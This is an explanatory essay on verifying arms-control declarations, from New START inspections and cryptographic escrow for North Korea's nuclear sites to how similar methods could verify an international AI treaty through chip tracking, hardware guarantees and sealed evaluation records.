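New START limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a guide that the US government prepared for the Senate, describes how each side reported its forces. The two countries exchanged databases within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and updated them every six months. Between updates they sent notifications. A country that took a missile out of its silo had to tell the other within five days. It also had to give 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory, which helped the other side follow the missile by satellite.

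Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a number that its owner could not change. If inspectors saw ten missiles at one base and ten at another a month later, the identifiers let them tell whether they had seen ten missiles or twenty. A single missile whose number was missing from the database would have exposed a false declaration. However, the owner applied the numbers itself, and for a missile inside a silo or canister, inspectors read a copy of the number displayed outside.

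The two sides also had to agree on what to count. They counted the actual warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as carrying one, however many it could hold, because neither country kept its bombers loaded day to day. An accurate total could therefore be well below the number of weapons a country could deliver. Both governments knew the rule, so neither was misled.

The public learned little. Either side could publish the overall totals for both countries, but map coordinates, identifiers and site diagrams stayed secret unless both agreed to release them.

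### One missile, picked on the day

An inspection of a missile base went like this:

1. The inspecting country gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without naming the base.
2. Within four hours of landing, the team named the base.
3. Within another hour, the host had to stop moving missiles there, opening silos and working on warheads.
4. The host brought the team to the base and gave its leader a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile carried.
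5. The leader then chose one missile, and the team counted its warheads, which the host could hide under individual covers.

The host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. Luck and colleagues recommend the same order for AI audits.

New START allowed the United States and Russia to each make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010). Each country used all 18 in 2011 (*New START Treaty Implementation Update*). By February 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications (*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*, 2023).

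### The odds of catching a false entry

Suppose a country declares 1,000 weapons, 20 of the entries are false, and inspectors check 18 entries at random. The chance that they miss all the false ones is

980/1000 × 979/999 × … × 963/983 ≈ 0.69

The inspectors have about a 31% chance of catching at least one of the 20 false entries. If the country left those entries in place for five years and the inspectors drew a new sample each year, the chance would rise to 84%. A government might consider even a 31% risk too high if being caught could end the treaty or start an arms race.

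Random checks are much better at exposing large frauds than small ones. With 100 false entries, 18 checks would catch at least one about 85% of the time, but with a single false entry the chance is 1.8%. If 20 entries were false, inspectors would have to check 138 entries to be 95% sure of catching at least one, which would take more than seven years at 18 checks a year.

The calculation assumes that inspectors are equally likely to pick any entry, that they can recognise a false one on sight, and that the host can't correct an entry after learning that they have picked it. It also covers only weapons on the list, so it doesn't account for a missile that the host hid and never declared.

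The true odds may have been higher or lower than 31%. Inspectors did not draw at random from all the missiles; they chose a base first and then usually one missile there. If they picked between two bases at random, a missile at a base with 50 would be three times as likely to be checked as one at a base with 150, so a cheat would put its false entries at the larger base. Only the ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons included warhead counts, and ten random checks would catch at least one of the 20 false entries only 18% of the time. But inspectors could also check the missiles stored at the base's maintenance facility, and satellite pictures could help them choose where to go.

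### Russia closes its silos

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia invoked a clause on temporary exemptions to close all its sites to inspectors. US officials objected that the clause was meant for specific conditions at particular sites. On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation, but Russia promised to respect the limits and keep announcing missile launches.

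No court could make Russia reopen its silos to inspectors. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and, in response, withheld its own six-monthly data in March and its routine notifications in June, which left both sides knowing less. In its last declaration, from September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* reports that US officials thought Russia had probably stayed under the limit until the end of that year, but warned they could not adequately verify this without inspections.

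New START expired on February 5, 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had turned down Putin's offer to keep to its central limits while they worked out a replacement. On November 19, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but no negotiations on new limits have begun. Trump wants a deal that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

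### A sealed map of North Korea

New START's data exchange began only after both countries had signed. North Korea has been reluctant to give the United States a full list of its nuclear sites before a settlement, because an attacker could use the list to choose targets if the talks collapsed. American negotiators have wanted the list early, since they can't judge an offer to disarm without knowing what it covers.

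*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit at the start to a complete list of sites and what each one holds, including warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and then open the list one site at a time. Although the paper calls this an escrow, no third party holds the records. North Korea would keep them and publish only a hash. Glaser and Philippe (2017) had already explored the idea for a country's warhead inventory in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*.

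The hash is the root of a Merkle tree whose layout follows a map of North Korea. The researchers lay a grid over the map, with lines one minute of latitude or longitude apart, which makes 420 × 360 = 151,200 points, each with its own place in the tree. North Korea writes the point's two grid numbers in binary, nine digits each, and joins them into an 18-digit string that gives the path down from the root, with 0 for left and 1 for right. At the end of each path it places a commitment, either to the details of a site or to the statement that there is no site there. The researchers expected about 100 to 200 real sites, so more than 99.8% of the places would be empty. Every place needs its own salt, or all the empty ones would have the same hash and the real sites would stand out.

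Each site's record has two layers. The outer layer contains:

- a random number chosen by North Korea, which serves as the salt
- a random number supplied by the inspectors, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it
- the type of site, its coordinates and its status
- a hash of the inner layer.

The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear materials at the site. North Korea could therefore admit the existence of a storage site months before revealing its contents. The inner layer needs its own salt.

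The process would then run in step with the diplomacy:

1. North Korea publishes the root, agrees to freeze production, and promises not to move weapons between sites.
2. It opens one site's record, with the 18 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root.
3. Inspectors visit, compare the contents with the record, and attach a tag to each item.
4. If both sides are satisfied, the United States makes a concession and North Korea opens another site.

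The most original part of this design is that the record includes entries for empty places. Suppose American analysts spot suspicious trucks at a location that North Korea has not yet revealed. They name the coordinates, and North Korea has to open the tree's entry for that location. If the entry describes a site, the two sides schedule an inspection, and if it says nothing is there, inspectors visit to make sure. With an ordinary list, North Korea could reply that the site was in the part it had not opened yet. This design prevents that because North Korea has already committed to an answer for every square mile or so of the country.

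An AI developer could use the same layout for its evaluations. Suppose it has 50 versions of a model and 200 standard tests. Before release, it could commit to a tree with 10,000 places, one for each combination of version and test, each containing either the result or "not run". If an employee later said that version 31 had failed the biological weapons test, a regulator could ask the company to open that one place. If the company had run the test but written "not run", it would have made a specific false statement, which is easier to prosecute than a gap in a summary. The company could still hide a test that was not on the standard list.

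### Where the escrow falls short

North Korea could leave a tunnel full of missiles out of its declaration and still publish a valid root. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to confirm that the opened records are correct, and on challenges to discourage omissions. A challenge works only if the United States already suspects a location, and making one may reveal what its satellites or spies have seen. The number of challenges would also have to be limited, since the United States could otherwise challenge all 151,200 points.

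The order in which records are opened matters here, as it does for sealed forecasts. Philippe and colleagues note that inspectors would gain more confidence by choosing sites at random, but that North Korea may prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. It could then open a hundred honest records and leave the false ones until last. Drawing random points from the map would not help much, because 18 draws would have a 98% chance of hitting none of 150 sites. If North Korea also committed to a numbered list of its sites, inspectors could draw numbers at random instead.

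Matching a record to a warhead is harder than matching it to a building, because inspectors have to confirm that a container holds a real weapon without learning how the weapon works. New START avoided this problem by counting covered objects on the front of a missile. Its inspectors could use radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear.

The hash function also has to stay secure for as long as the negotiations last, which could be decades. The researchers suggest letting each side nominate a hash function it trusts, then combining the two so that the declaration stays both binding and secret as long as either function remains secure. Publishing two ordinary hashes side by side would also keep the declaration binding if either function held, but a weakness in either might reveal the contents. If doubts arose later, North Korea could commit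 to the same records again with a newer function.

No government has publicly adopted the scheme, but other researchers have extended the idea. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to track warheads without intrusive inspections. The system could show that a country's records comply with a limit, but not that every warhead has a record.

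The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an approach that does not need a treaty. A country announces a limit on its missiles in silos and commits to a declaration of which silos are empty. It then shows silos chosen using publicly available random numbers, and anyone with commercial satellite pictures can look inside. With New START gone, a government could begin this on its own, though it could also stop at any time.

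### South Africa's records and the Soviet Union's secret

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them around 1990 and 1991. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide. It did not mention the weapons until March 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them to parliament.

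The IAEA had no sealed inventory from the 1980s to open, but it could check the declaration against the physics of uranium enrichment. Uranium-235, the isotope that South Africa's bombs used, does not disappear in an enrichment plant, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste

Inspectors reviewed years of operating records from the enrichment plant. The figures did not balance at first, but after further work they found the declared stock consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also interviewed staff, visited the former weapons sites and watched South Africa make its old test shafts unusable. They reported no sign that the declaration was incomplete, though this did not prove that nothing was missing. South Africa had destroyed many of its weapons documents before de Klerk's speech.

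The plant's staff had kept those records to run the plant, long before anyone expected foreigners to read them. A forger would have had to change years of figures so that they still balanced and agreed with the waste in storage. South Africa also had good reason to cooperate, because it had already given up the weapons and wanted other countries to believe it.

The Soviet Union was one of the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet government wanted to keep its biological weapons, and secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. When members began exchanging yearly declarations about laboratories and disease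 outbreaks in 1987, the Soviet Union took part without revealing the programme.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that it had existed. Hashing the Soviet declarations would not have made them less misleading. A sealed account is useful evidence of a lie only if someone can later learn the truth from another source.

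### What could stand in for a missile

An AI treaty would need something that inspectors could count, as New START counted missiles. None of the candidates fits perfectly.

| What inspectors could count | What would help them | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Few factories make them, and each can carry a serial number | Keep chips that it bought before tracking began |
| Data centres | Large ones use a lot of power and have visible cooling equipment | Spread the chips over many small buildings |
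| Training runs | Chips can log traces of the model they are training | Use chips that nobody has declared |
| Model weights | A hash identifies an exact copy | Copy the file, or change one number to get a new hash |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for verifying training through the chips. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights, and give inspectors hashes of it. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot, the two sides would check that the training described in the transcript would have produced those weights, using a method that keeps the data confidential. Snapshots would be checked against the transcript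 much as missiles in their silos are checked against a declaration in arms control.

Random sampling works well here because a large training run leaves traces on many chips. If a developer used 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, checking 29 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it used 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that inspecting a chip used in the run always detects that use, and that the developer has declared all its chips.

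Inspectors could also borrow the IAEA's accounting method and compare a data centre's declared computing with its capacity. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours available a day. If its declared work accounts for 180,000 and its electricity bills show that the chips were rarely idle, the developer would have to explain the other 60,000. Computing is harder to account for than uranium, though, because a developer could blame the difference on inefficient software or failed jobs, and an inspector would find that hard to disprove.

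*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes monitoring every AI chip, rather than a random sample, with a small "guarantee processor". The processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. It could certify that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also stop the chip from running unless the owner installed an update every few months, and a group of governments could jointly control those updates.

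That proposal expresses confidence that some version is feasible, but acknowledges that early ones may have to compromise on security. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a government that owns the chip and can work on it in private for years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would rely less on unproven hardware. Countries would accept continuous checks at declared chip sites, probably using inspectors and tamper-proof cameras as well as monitoring on the chips. The IAEA's round-the-clock surveillance at nuclear sites is a precedent, but the treaty's checks would be far more intrusive than New START's 18 visits a year.

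### A data centre that neither side controls

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that governments and companies should start building this kind of infrastructure now, because the full version would take a few years of research and engineering. Harack expects it to be worth building for uses outside arms control too, since the same equipment could show customers which model they are using and show several regulators that a company complies with their rules.

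Harack thinks today's secure enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models and that developers could already use them widely. The trials so far, with GPT-2 and a small version of Gemini, give only limited support for this. Harack would not rely on current enclaves to protect state secrets against a determined attack by the United States or China.

For those secrets, Harack suggests combining commitments with a neutral data centre that both countries guard. Suppose China wants to show that a civilian data centre did no military work in March. While the centre runs, its hardware publishes commitments to each computation. In April, China brings the original data to the neutral site. The computers there check the data against the commitments, run tests that both sides have approved, and release only the verdict. Both sides can read all the testing code in advance and confirm that it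 keeps no copy of the data, whereas a human inspector can't be made to forget what they have seen.

The weak point is the hardware that makes the commitments in March. If China could run some computations without triggering a commitment, the neutral site would correctly assess an incomplete record. The United States would have to inspect that hardware closely, or the two countries would have to build it together.

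### Undeclared computers and copied models

A country with a hidden data centre could pass every check at its declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of an AI treaty most likely to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous models falls. They cite Epoch AI, which located the data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies could probably do much better. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this still leaves hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner.

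Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips are only about 0.05% of the world's total, so a country could hide a powerful cluster without leaving an obvious gap in the global figures.

New chips are easier to track. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Until governments start tracking, every chip sold adds to the number they would have to find later.

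Model weights are much harder to count than chips. A missile takes a factory months to build, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a pocket-sized drive in minutes without leaving a trace on the original. Shavit accepts that people could copy a forbidden model undetected and run it on consumer hardware, and so focuses on preventing its creation. A hash can't distinguish one copy from another, as unique identifiers did for missiles, because every exact copy has the same hash. Changing a single weight also produces a different hash, even though the model behaves almost identically.

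Small-scale cheating also matters more with AI than with warheads. If Russia had hidden one warhead among 1,549, 18 inspections would probably have missed it, but the military balance would hardly have changed. One concealed model that can design a pathogen or break into power grids could be as dangerous as a hundred, because its owner can copy it at will.

The guarantee processors could limit copying by encrypting a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only other approved chips could run them. This would protect only models trained on such chips from the start. For a model that already exists, inspectors could confirm that a developer had deleted its declared copies, but they could not rule out an undeclared copy hidden on a drive.
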